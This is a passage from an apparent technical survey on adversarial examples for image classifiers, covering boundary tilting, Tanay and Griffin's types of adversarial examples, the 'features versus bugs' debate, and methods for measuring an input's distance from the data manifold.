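The main formula in the 2016 paper reverses these signs, with a plus for class I and a minus for class J. The derivation in its appendix supports the signs given here, although its last line repeats the error. As a check, changing c₀ from 0 to 0.25 in the example above moves the boundary to 0.25 from the first mean and 0.75 from the second. Direct measurement then gives a strength of 74.5 degrees for the first class and 50.2 degrees for the second, as expected, since the first class is closer to the boundary. The printed formula wrongly assigns 74.5 degrees to the second class.

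The deviation angle alone does not show this effect. With α = 0 and r = 0.5, the boundary is parallel to the nearest-centroid boundary, but the strengths are 45 and 18.4 degrees. The average distance does not show it either, because a boundary that shifts without turning gets closer to one class by the same amount as it gets farther from the other. The average would stay the same even if the boundary shifted so far that all the data lay on one side. So it is worth computing both strengths from the full formula before quoting a single angle.

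### Boundary tilting

A boundary can have a large α and still classify the data well if it leans in a direction where the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin call this direction z and write the weight vector as

c = cos θ · u + sin θ · z

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to z, and θ is the boundary's inclination along z. Tilting the boundary means changing θ, while adjusting the offset so that the boundary still crosses the data in the same place.

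If the data don't vary along z, tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ multiplies every score by cos θ₂/cos θ₁. This factor is positive for any inclination below 90 degrees, so no prediction changes, because every score keeps its sign. But every distance to the boundary shrinks by the same factor. In the drawing, tilting the vertical boundary into the slanted one multiplies all the distances by 0.28.

Real data usually vary a little in every direction that matters, so some predictions change. Tanay and Griffin work out how many when the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance v_z along z and v_u along u. If k = √(v_z/v_u), the share of the data whose predicted class changes is

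(1/π) × [arctan(k tan θ₂) − arctan(k tan θ₁)]

One way to derive the formula is to stretch the z axis until the cloud of data is round. Two lines through the centre of a round cloud enclose a share of the points equal to the angle between the lines divided by π, and the stretching multiplies the tangent of each boundary's inclination by k.

With a variance ratio of one in a million, k is 0.001, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data. The table extends this example to steeper tilts. It shows the boundary's distance from the class means relative to that distance at 9 degrees, assuming the means don't differ along z.

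| Final inclination | Share reclassified | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| 81 degrees | 0.2% | 16% |
| 89 degrees | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 89.9 degrees | 17% | 0.18% |

With a variance ratio of 1/100, the tilt to 81 degrees would reclassify 17% of the data. The error rate can rise by at most 17 percentage points, and may rise by less because some of the changes correct earlier mistakes. The formula assumes that data are densest at the boundary, but real classes often have a gap between them, so it probably overstates the damage for well-separated classes.

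Tilting along a direction perpendicular to the line between the means also increases the deviation angle. If φ is the angle between u and that line, then cos α = cos θ cos φ. For example, when φ = 30 degrees and θ = 81 degrees, α is 82 degrees. As θ approaches 90 degrees, so does α, whatever φ is. So if the data have a direction of very low variance, every linear classifier has a counterpart that performs almost identically but has much stronger adversarial examples.

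Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, confirmed this on trained models. They made a network for photographs of house numbers more sensitive to directions in which its training images barely vary. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of 22. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, some of which carried a planted signal too faint to see. Those networks learned to respond to the signal with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The experiments show that tilting is enough to make a network fragile and that ordinary training can pick up low-variance signals, but they don't show that tilting is why networks trained on unaltered data are fragile.

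### Why a close boundary needs a direction of low variance

A boundary close to a class can't classify it well unless the class varies little in the direction of the boundary. Let σ be the standard deviation of class I along c. If the class has no extreme outliers, a substantial share of its members (16% for a normal distribution) lie more than σ closer to the boundary than the mean. An accurate classifier must get at least some of these members right, so the boundary must lie beyond those ones, more than σ from the mean.

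Strong adversarial examples therefore require a small σ. Suppose the means are 10 apart and a central boundary has α = 81 degrees. Each mean is then 5 × cos 81° ≈ 0.78 from the boundary, so the classifier can be accurate only if the data's standard deviation along c is below 0.78. For normally distributed data and an error rate of about 2%, the limit is about 0.39.

This argument explains where to look for a tilt, but low variance alone doesn't bring a boundary close to the data. In the drawing, the data don't vary vertically at all, yet the vertical boundary is as far from both classes as it can be.

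### A class and a classifier, not one input

The formula uses only class means, so every member of a class gets the same strength. The circles' distances from the slanted boundary range from 0.28 to 0.84, but they all have a strength of 73.7 degrees.

Replacing the class mean with a single input doesn't fix this. In Shi and Ding's data with 361 dimensions, the best boundary is also the nearest-centroid boundary, so α is 0. A typical input is at a distance of 4 from the boundary and about 19 from its class mean, almost entirely because of noise. Its mirror image across the boundary is 8 from the input and about 19 from the other class mean. The formula would give arctan(19/8), or 67 degrees, instead of 0.

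It is better to report α for the class and give the input's own distance to the boundary separately. Dividing that distance by half the distance between the means makes it comparable with cos α. The nearest circle is 0.28 from the boundary, which gives 0.28/2 = 0.14. Its class has cos α = 0.28, so this circle is half as far from the boundary as a typical one.

The means also have to be accurate, because random error in them can make an upright boundary look tilted. With 50 of Shi and Ding's inputs per class, this error would turn the estimated line between the means by about 25 degrees, compared with about 4 degrees with 2,000 per class.

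### Where zero lies

The nearest-centroid classifier has an adversarial strength of 0 even if it has adversarial examples under the strict condition. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge this and treat the classifier as the one that minimises the adversarial phenomenon. Their choice is reasonable because this classifier maximises the average distance to the boundary, but other reference points are possible.

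*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) measures tilt from the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest data points. The two references can differ a lot. Adding one circle at (0, 0) to a drawing with thousands of circles would barely move the class mean, but it would turn the maximum-margin classifier by 45 degrees, because that classifier depends only on the points nearest the gap. A measure based on the maximum margin is therefore more sensitive to a single unusual or mislabelled point.

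Some sources describe tilt the opposite way. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) states that the required perturbation gets smaller as the tilt decreases. This makes sense if the survey measures the angle from the data manifold, so that a boundary lying almost flat against the data has an angle near zero. Comparing published angles therefore requires knowing what each one is measured from.

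A more serious difficulty is that the most accurate classifier can have a large α. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier has the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ, which gives extra weight to directions of low variance. This vector points the same way as μ only in special cases, such as when variance is equal in every direction.

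Suppose the means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies 15.6% of the data. The best classifier has a weight vector in the direction (1, 10) and misclassifies 7.9%, but its α is 79 degrees and its boundary is only a fifth as far from the means as the nearest-centroid boundary. The tilt is useful because the vertical direction carries real information about the class. Shi and Ding's setting avoids this conflict by giving every direction the same variance. In general, α has to be read together with the error rate.

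### Overfitting as the cause of tilt

Tanay and Griffin suspect that the adversarial examples of deep networks come from a non-linear kind of tilting caused by overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues against this with an experiment on ordinary images. The experimenters slightly perturbed each training image so that a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like nearly unchanged pictures with wrong labels.

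Networks trained on this set could still classify normal test images. When the new labels were random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. When every class received the label of one fixed other class, it was 43.7% and 64.4% on the same two datasets. The second design is more convincing because anything the networks learned from the visible objects would have led to wrong answers on the test images. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the original training sample, networks trained on them should have done no better than chance.

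The result shows that overfitting isn't the whole cause of adversarial examples, but it may still cause some of them. The same paper cites work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't fool other networks and found that they can't be used to train a good classifier. Both kinds of adversarial example probably occur. The definition of α applies either way, because α describes where the boundary lies, not how training put it there.

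### Dependence on how the inputs are scaled

Rescaling all the inputs by the same factor leaves α unchanged, but rescaling some entries more than others changes it. Stretching the vertical axis of the drawing by a factor of 10 changes the slanted boundary's weight vector from (7, 24) to (7, 2.4) and reduces α from 73.7 to 18.9 degrees. Compressing the axis by the same factor instead raises α to 88.3 degrees. The classifier's predictions are the same in all three cases.

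The angle therefore needs to be measured in units where equal distances represent comparably visible changes. Raw pixel values are imperfect for this, but much better than the standardised inputs that many training programs use. A weight vector learned from standardised inputs has to be converted to pixel units first, by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its pixel.

Scaling the data before training also changes which boundary the classifier learns. Tanay and Griffin standardised each pixel of their handwritten 3s and 7s before training a linear classifier. The test error was only 1.2%, but converting the weights back to pixels gave an α of 0.95 × π/2, or 85.5 degrees. With whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, the error was 1.5%, α was indistinguishable from 90 degrees, and adversarial perturbations were around 10⁻¹⁸ in length. Rounding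 errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them until they dominated the weight vector. Setting a minimum variance for rescaling a direction would prevent this.

### More than two classes and curved boundaries

A linear classifier with several classes has a separate angle for each pair of classes, so ten digits give 45 angles. A network's boundary is curved, so its direction changes from place to place, and Tanay and Griffin accept in their 2018 article that one angle can't describe it. They replace the network near each image with a local linear classifier, as DeepFool does, but they don't define a new measure of strength.

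Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, come closest to a direct extension. They object that a single direction between class means is unlikely to suit a complicated boundary. For each input, they measure the cosine of the angle between the network's local gradient and the direction to the nearest possible member of the closest wrong class. A cosine of 1 means that the network is most sensitive to the change that would turn the input into a member of that class.

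The paper proves that if the network is linear around two inputs of different classes, and the boundary between those classes is the nearest one to both, then the sum of their boundary distances equals the distance between them multiplied by the cosine. In the drawing, the circle at (−2, 1) and the cross at (2, 1) are 4 apart and the cosine is 0.28. The product is 1.12, which equals the sum of their boundary distances of 0.56 each. The relation also held closely for networks trained on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where the nearest point of the other class is known.

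On real images, the cosine doesn't reliably rank networks trained in different ways. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared three kinds of training on MNIST, with pixel values from −1 to 1. One kind rewarded the network directly for a high cosine.

| Training | Average cosine | Euclidean budget at which half the images are misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.075 | 2.19 |
| Rewarded for a high cosine | 0.592 | 3.55 |
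| Adversarial | 0.181 | 4.32 |

Both special methods improved on ordinary training, but the network with the highest cosine wasn't the most robust. Among adversarially trained networks, the correlation between cosine and robustness was 0.996 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.28 on a set of chest X-rays. The CIFAR-10 cosines were only 0.008 for ordinary training and 0.041 for adversarial training, so both angles were within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

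One problem is that nobody knows the nearest possible member of another class for a real image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimated it with a generative network. On artificial images where they knew the correct direction, the directions estimated by the method they used for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.66 with the correct one.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues avoid the generative network by using random pairs of training images that the classifier assigns to different classes. They average the cosine of the angle between the line joining each pair and the gradient at a random point on that line. This is easy to compute, but the line includes all the ordinary variation between the two images. On Shi and Ding's data, even the best possible boundary would score only about 8/28 = 0.29. The average is therefore useful for comparing classifiers on the same data,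 but it doesn't give a boundary's absolute tilt.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training reduces tilt. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, trained small two-layer networks to separate two normally distributed classes in the plane. Ordinary training produced a boundary tilted along the direction of low variance, and training against stronger attacks removed more of the tilt. For more than two dimensions, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* proves only that robust training can reduce the largest angle that any pair of means could produce, which doesn't guarantee a smaller angle for the means in a given dataset.

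*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a newer explanation based on dimension rather than angles. It attributes fragility to a network's perceptual manifold (the set of all inputs the network confidently assigns to a class) having a much higher dimension than the set of natural images of that class. This explanation applies directly to curved boundaries, but it doesn't replace α as a measure for a linear classifier. For a deep network, the closest available substitute for α is the local cosine, which should be reported with a boundary distance measured using a strong attack.

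## Types 0, 1 and 2: sorting by angle and error rate

A large deviation angle can make a classifier more accurate. In the previous section's example with two stretched classes, the most accurate classifier had an α of 79 degrees, because a direction with little variance still carried information about the class. Another classifier could have the same angle with no gain in accuracy. Tanay and Griffin separate these cases by plotting every linear classifier's deviation angle against its error rate.

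### The diagram

The nearest-centroid classifier has an angle of 0. Tanay and Griffin discard any classifier with a higher error rate than this one. Among the rest, they call a classifier optimal if no other classifier with the same error rate has a smaller angle. The optimal classifiers form a curve that starts at the nearest-centroid classifier, and the error rate falls along it as the angle grows. The curve ends at the "label boundary", the classifier with the smallest angle among those with the lowest error rate a linear classifier can reach.

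The three types follow from this curve:

- Type 0 adversarial examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier. They exist because real classes are rarely mirror images of each other.
- Type 1 adversarial examples affect classifiers tilted no further than the label boundary. Better accuracy can repay a tilt of this size.
- Type 2 adversarial examples affect classifiers tilted further than the label boundary. Some other classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples.

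For the two stretched classes, turning a boundary around the midpoint between the means gives these error rates:

| α | Error rate | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15.6% | 0 |
| 40° | 13.6% | 1 |
| 70° | 9.7% | 1 |
| 79° (label boundary) | 7.9% | 1 |
| 82° | 9.7% | 2 |

The classifiers at 70 and 82 degrees make the same number of errors, but the boundary at 82 degrees is 2.5 times closer to the class means.

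Like α, the type describes a classifier, so every adversarial example against that classifier has the same type. The type doesn't measure strength. Type 1 examples can be very strong, as they are at 79 degrees here, and type 2 examples can be weak if the label boundary is hardly tilted.

The definition of type 1 also covers some tilt that does not lower the error rate. Suppose the stretched data had a third dimension in which nothing varied. Tilting the 40-degree classifier along it until α reached 70 degrees would leave the error at 13.6%, but the examples would still count as type 1 because the angle would be below 79 degrees. It is therefore worth also reporting the excess angle, which is the difference between a classifier's angle and the smallest angle known to give the same error rate.

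### Why regularisation changes the angle

Nobody knows the label boundary for real data. Researchers usually approximate it by varying the regularisation, here a penalty on large weights during training. Tanay and Griffin (2018) explain why this penalty controls the tilt.

A linear classifier's score is the length of its weight vector, ‖w‖, multiplied by the input's signed distance from the boundary. The distance is positive when the classifier is right. A support vector machine's training loss for one input is 1 minus the score, or 0 if the score is more than 1.

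With a strong penalty, ‖w‖ is so small that almost every product stays below 1. The average loss is then 1 minus ‖w‖ times the average distance to the boundary, so training maximizes that distance. This distance is proportional to cos α, so α goes to 0.

With a weak penalty, ‖w‖ grows until correctly classified inputs add nothing to the loss unless they are right next to the boundary. Almost all the loss then comes from misclassified inputs, so training tilts the boundary in whatever direction removes those mistakes, even if the only one left is a mislabelled image.

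### Assigning a type

Sweeping the penalty from strong to weak therefore produces a series of classifiers that starts near the nearest-centroid classifier and ends with overfitted ones. For each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, Tanay and Griffin trained 81 support vector machines on 3,000 images per class, with penalties from 10⁻¹ to 10⁷. Their sweep suggests a procedure for a linear classifier:

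1. Compute the class means in pixel units, and measure the nearest-centroid classifier's error on held-out data.
2. Train linear classifiers with a wide range of penalties on the same training data.
3. Reset each classifier's offset if necessary. Under a very strong penalty the loss hardly depends on the offset when the classes are equally large, so training can leave the boundary far off centre. Tanay and Griffin saw very high error rates for this reason when separating 1s from 8s.
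4. Record the angle and held-out error of each classifier, and use the one with the lowest error as a stand-in for the label boundary. If several are about equally accurate, choose the one with the smallest angle.
5. Compare the classifier under study with the stand-in. An angle near 0 means type 0. A larger angle means type 1 if it doesn't exceed the stand-in's and type 2 if it does. A classifier with a higher error rate than the nearest-centroid classifier falls outside the scheme.
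6. Check whether the tilt is useful by removing the parts of the weight vector that lie along the directions of lowest variance. If the held-out error doesn't rise, those parts of the tilt bought no accuracy.

The last step matters because the sweep covers only one path through the diagram, and a classifier off that path may be more accurate or less tilted. Sampling error also makes an error rate of 1.5%, measured on 2,000 test images, uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points, so the stand-in's angle may be uncertain too.

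### The support vector machine experiments

Tanay and Griffin first tested the effect of regularisation on their toy problem with black and white half-images. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. No classifier can do better than chance on the noise images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. The nearest-centroid classifier achieves this rate, so its boundary is also the label boundary, and tilting it can't lower the error rate.

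With regularisation, the support vector machine had a training error of 2.2% and an α of 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the training error fell to 0% and α rose to 0.97, or 87 degrees. The boundary had tilted to fit the noise images, which brought it about 21 times closer to the data on average. The perturbations needed to fool this classifier were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

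Strictly speaking, both classifiers have type 2 adversarial examples, since even 3 degrees exceeds the label boundary's angle of 0. Tanay and Griffin attribute the 3 degrees to slight overfitting and call the resulting examples very weak. Anyone reporting type 2 examples should therefore also report the angle.

Some tilt is useful when classifying handwritten 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines with seven values of C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10. A larger C means weaker regularisation. The angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. The test error was lowest at the middle value, C = 10⁻². At the three larger values, the training error approached 0% while the test error rose.

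They assigned type 0 to the smallest C, type 1 to the next three values and type 2 to the three largest. To see which way each boundary had tilted, they took the 783 directions perpendicular to the line between the class means and ranked them by how much the data varied along each. The type 1 boundaries had tilted mainly along high-variance directions, while the type 2 boundaries had tilted more along low-variance ones. None had tilted along directions in which the images don't vary at all, because those directions can't help to fit any of the images.

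### Whitening, and a weak point in the sweep

Regularisation no longer controls α when it acts on rescaled inputs. Tanay and Griffin tuned the regularisation of the whitened classifier from the previous section for the best accuracy, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could still fool it, and so could random changes of that size.

The penalty treats all whitened directions alike. A weight of 1 on a direction whose original standard deviation was 0.001 becomes a weight of 1,000 in pixel units, but the penalty still counts it as 1. Most of the whitened classifier's weight ended up on a few pixels in the top right corner of the image.

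These results also show a problem with using the lowest test error to find the label boundary. The classifier trained on standardised pixels, with an α of 0.95 of a right angle, was slightly more accurate than the seven trained on raw pixels. If it were included in the sweep, it would become the stand-in for the label boundary, and the three overfitted classifiers, with angles up to 0.92, would change from type 2 to type 1.

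Tanay and Griffin call the examples against the rescaled classifiers type 2, which is probably right because many of the heavily weighted pixels are at the edge of the image, where they don't affect the digit. But the angles and error rates alone don't prove it. Proving it would require a less tilted classifier with the same accuracy, and the last step of the procedure is to look for one.

### Do deep networks suffer from type 2?

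Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks. If they are right, the adversarial examples of those networks are also of type 2, and suitable regularisation could remove them without reducing accuracy. They based this hypothesis mainly on the visual resemblance between the perturbations that fool deep networks and the noise patterns that fool overfitted linear classifiers. They acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

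Their 2018 experiment with weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights at every training step, supports the hypothesis for a small network. They trained LeNet on MNIST with a decay of 10⁻⁴ and again with 10⁻¹. The stronger decay reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the perturbations needed to fool the network became larger and easier for people to interpret. Removing a type 2 tilt should improve accuracy and robustness together, as happened here. But they found that weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear.

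Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) claimed in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that most adversarial examples seen in practice are type 2, but their results for a linear classifier suggest otherwise. They used logistic regression to separate 3s from 7s, starting from the difference between the class means and adding weight decay. Under an L∞ attack with ε = 0.25, the error was 59%, compared with 99% in earlier work, but the error on unmodified digits was 4% instead of 1.6%. If reducing tilt lowers accuracy, then at least some of the tilt was useful, which is characteristic of type 1.

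Galloway and colleagues found that weight decay modestly improved the accuracy under attack of a small four-layer network on CIFAR-10, usually by 3 to 6 percentage points at L∞ budgets below 16/255. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay was more accurate, though its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that, among much larger networks trained on attacked images, those with a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ or 2 × 10⁻⁴ could match the clean accuracy of one with 5 × 10⁻⁴ but were less robust. Some of their fragility therefore came with no gain in clean accuracy, as the type 2 hypothesis predicts. This doesn't show that stronger decay would remove the rest of it.

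### Perturbations that carry predictive features

The main evidence against the hypothesis is the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where networks trained on perturbed, mislabelled images could still classify normal ones. The drawing of circles and crosses shows why this result is hard to explain with type 2 alone.

Suppose someone pushes every circle across the slanted boundary and relabels it a cross, then does the reverse with the crosses. The relabelled "crosses" are now on the left and above the data line, and the relabelled "circles" are on the right and below it. A new classifier trained on these points could learn that high points are crosses, which doesn't help classify the original data because those points all lie at the same height. It could also learn that points on the left are crosses, which is wrong for the original data. Either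 way it would do no better than chance. The networks in the real experiment did far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained something that predicts the class of new images, as in type 1.

The paper's explanation is that networks learn useful but non-robust features. A feature is any function that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the true label, and non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can reverse that correlation. This definition doesn't separate type 1 from type 2. The slanted boundary's score meets it, because the score predicts every label correctly until someone pushes the points off the line. But the slant doesn't improve accuracy. The relabelling experiment is more informative than the definition, because it tests whether the perturbation itself predicts anything.

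Another experiment in the paper changed the data instead of the training method. The experimenters altered the pixels of unrelated images until each one produced the same internal features in an adversarially trained network as a chosen training image, then gave it that training image's label. The new training set mostly contained features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on it produced a partly robust network, so the vulnerability depends on the features in the data as well as the training method.

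Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). At an L∞ budget of 3/255, robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255 it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that in the version of the relabelling experiment with random labels, features people can recognise could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy, because the attack adds faint traces of them to the image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the version with fixed label swaps guards against this, because there the recognisable features point to the wrong class.

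### Examples that are plain errors

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that adversarial examples without predictive features also exist. The attack must fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, keep the original label. At a budget of 8/255, it fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but the same images produced the chosen wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

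Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of image. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, while one trained on the non-transferring examples classified 2.5% correctly. The second result is below chance because the network had learned to match the visible objects with the wrong labels.

Nakkiran also built a dataset very similar to the one in Tanay and Griffin's corrupted toy problem. The images are all black or all white (pixel values of −1 or 1) with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can resist any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data produced a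 robust network. The longer training caused the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argue that fixing the bugs won't be enough as long as networks also rely on fragile features that predict the class. That seems right, but it leaves open how common each kind of adversarial example is.

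Whether a feature is predictive can also depend on the data used to test it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones from those that are only artefacts of a dataset. A tilt towards an artefact would count as type 1 because it would improve accuracy on test images from the same dataset, but it might be useless on photographs from elsewhere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that features as useful as natural ones should be enough to learn good general representations of images.

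### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights. For each successful adversarial example, they compared the copies' average output on the original image with their average output on the changed one. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies' output also changes as it would between classes. A result near 0 means the perturbation exploits a fault in the attacked network alone, and Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug.

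The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights for which small changes barely affect the loss.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs. At the standard budget of 8/255, almost all successful attacks also affected the copies. On an adversarially trained network, bugs still made up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

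Sharpness-aware minimisation comes close to testing whether better regularisation would fix deep networks. It removed many of the bugs and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L∞ perturbation needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, robust accuracy was below 1% with or without sharpness-aware minimisation.

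Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis therefore seems right about some adversarial examples at very small budgets, and wrong about most at the budgets researchers usually test. This conclusion is uncertain partly because Crawford and colleagues trained every copy on the same images. If those images contain noise that every copy overfits in the same way, the method counts the result as a shared feature, although Tanay and Griffin would call it type 2. Training the copies on separate halves of the data would help distinguish this overfitting from shared features.

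### Applying the types to a network

A network has no single deviation angle and no known label boundary, so it can't have a type in the strict sense. The nearest substitute is to train a few copies, preferably on different data, and see whether the adversarial example changes their answers too. An example that fools only the original network resembles type 2, while one that also fools the copies resembles type 1. Removing the weakness behind a type 1 example may reduce accuracy. Crawford and colleagues expect real examples to fall on a spectrum between the two types, so the score is more informative than the type.

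If the network was trained with random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, a check that takes less computation is to apply the same changes to an adversarial image and see whether its label changes. Crawford and colleagues did this with images made with a budget of 16/255. Images from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made with Nakkiran's method returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. The result depends on how strong the random changes were during training, so the check works best for comparing examples against the same network.

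A perturbation's type in a deep network is hard to judge from its appearance, because the perturbations in the relabelling experiment carry predictive features even though they also look meaningless to people.

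## Finding how far an input lies from the data manifold

A perturbation that looks like noise may still move an image in a direction in which natural images vary. To find out, we can measure how far the changed input lies from the data manifold. This is the distance from the input x to its projection π(x), the nearest point on the manifold:

‖x − π(x)‖

In the drawing of circles and crosses, this distance is the height above or below the data line. The shortest push from the circle at (−2, 1) to the slanted boundary ends at about (−1.84, 1.54), which is 0.54 from the manifold.

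The manifold of natural photographs is unknown, so every method works from an estimate of it. Some methods return a distance in pixels, while others return a density or a dimension, which is at best an indirect sign of distance.

### Splitting a perturbation in two

Close to any one point, a smooth manifold of dimension k is almost flat, and its k tangent directions span a flat surface. Projecting the perturbation r onto this surface gives the part along the manifold, r_on. The rest, r_off = r − r_on, points away from it. The two parts are at right angles, so

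‖r‖² = ‖r_on‖² + ‖r_off‖²

The push on the circle is about (0.16, 0.54), and 7.8% of its squared length lies along the data line. For comparison, a random direction in n dimensions has on average k/n of its squared length along a k-dimensional manifold. In the drawing this is 1/2, so the push is less aligned with the data line than a random direction would be on average.

If CIFAR-10 images lie near a 20-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has only 20/3072 = 0.65% of its squared length along the manifold, and leaves it at about 85 degrees. Almost any perturbation would therefore make a near-right angle with the manifold, so such an angle alone is of little use in characterizing an adversarial example.

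About two thirds of random directions would have between 0.45% and 0.86% along this manifold, so a single example at 0.5% is unremarkable. The best comparison is with many random perturbations of the same length, clipped to the same pixel range. Clipping matters for digits because a black background pixel can only get lighter.

### Projection through a known generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the distance on artificial data. Their FONTS dataset contains 28 × 28 pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Six numbers, z, determine how a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter to produce the image dec(z). To project a changed image x̃, they searched for the z that minimises

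‖dec(z) − x̃‖

while keeping the original letter and typeface. The search took 100 gradient steps per image.

Stutz and colleagues attacked a classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3, stopping as soon as its prediction changed, and projected 4,377 adversarial examples onto the data manifold. The projection was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. They concluded that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles.

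The distances clearly show that the examples left the manifold, but the angle is much weaker evidence. The manifold spans six of the 784 directions, so even a random perturbation has only 0.8% of its squared length along the manifold, and its distance from the manifold is 99.6% of its length.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a right angle. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold, the loss can rise only in directions that leave it, so its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. This is a good reason to think the right angle is not just chance, but the assumption of constant loss fails where the manifold crosses the boundary between two classes.

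A search through a generator can overestimate the distance if it stops at a poor match. Fixing the letter and typeface can also lead to an overestimate, since a different typeface might give a closer match.

### Projection onto nearest neighbours

For EMNIST, a larger successor to MNIST, Stutz and colleagues had no generator, so they approximated the manifold near each image from real examples:

1. Find the 50 nearest neighbours of the changed image.
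2. Subtract the original image from each, and make the differences the columns of a matrix X.
3. Find the combination β of these columns that minimises ‖Xβ − r‖.
4. Take ‖r − Xβ‖ as the distance to the manifold.

Searching the dataset takes most of the computation, and the least-squares problem is small. Across 3,837 adversarial examples, the distance to the manifold was again close to the perturbation's length. A further 667 examples, built to stay on a learned manifold, were clearly closer, so the method does detect a difference. But a random perturbation would also seem to leave the manifold almost at right angles, since 50 directions out of 784 capture only 6.4% of its squared length.

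The procedure needs the original image, so it can't test an input of unknown origin. The measured distance also depends on the number of neighbours. Each additional neighbour captures about another 1/784 of a random perturbation's squared length, and with 784 independent neighbours the distance is zero for every input.

The manifold also curves between the original and its neighbours, which causes another error. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) describes this curvature with the reach, τ, the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. The paper's formula implies that a neighbour at distance s can lie up to s²/(2τ) off the tangent surface. If the reach were 10 and the neighbours were 5 away, this would be 1.25, several times the length of a typical CIFAR-10 perturbation.

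More data reduces these errors very slowly. Koulakis and Seibold cite a result showing that the worst-case error of the best possible estimate shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(2 + k)), where N is the number of images and k is the dimension of the manifold. For a 20-dimensional manifold, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many images.

### A learned generative model

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Its possible outputs form a surface of at most k dimensions, so the distance from an image to its reconstruction could serve as a proxy for the image's distance to the data manifold. Computing it takes one pass through the network.

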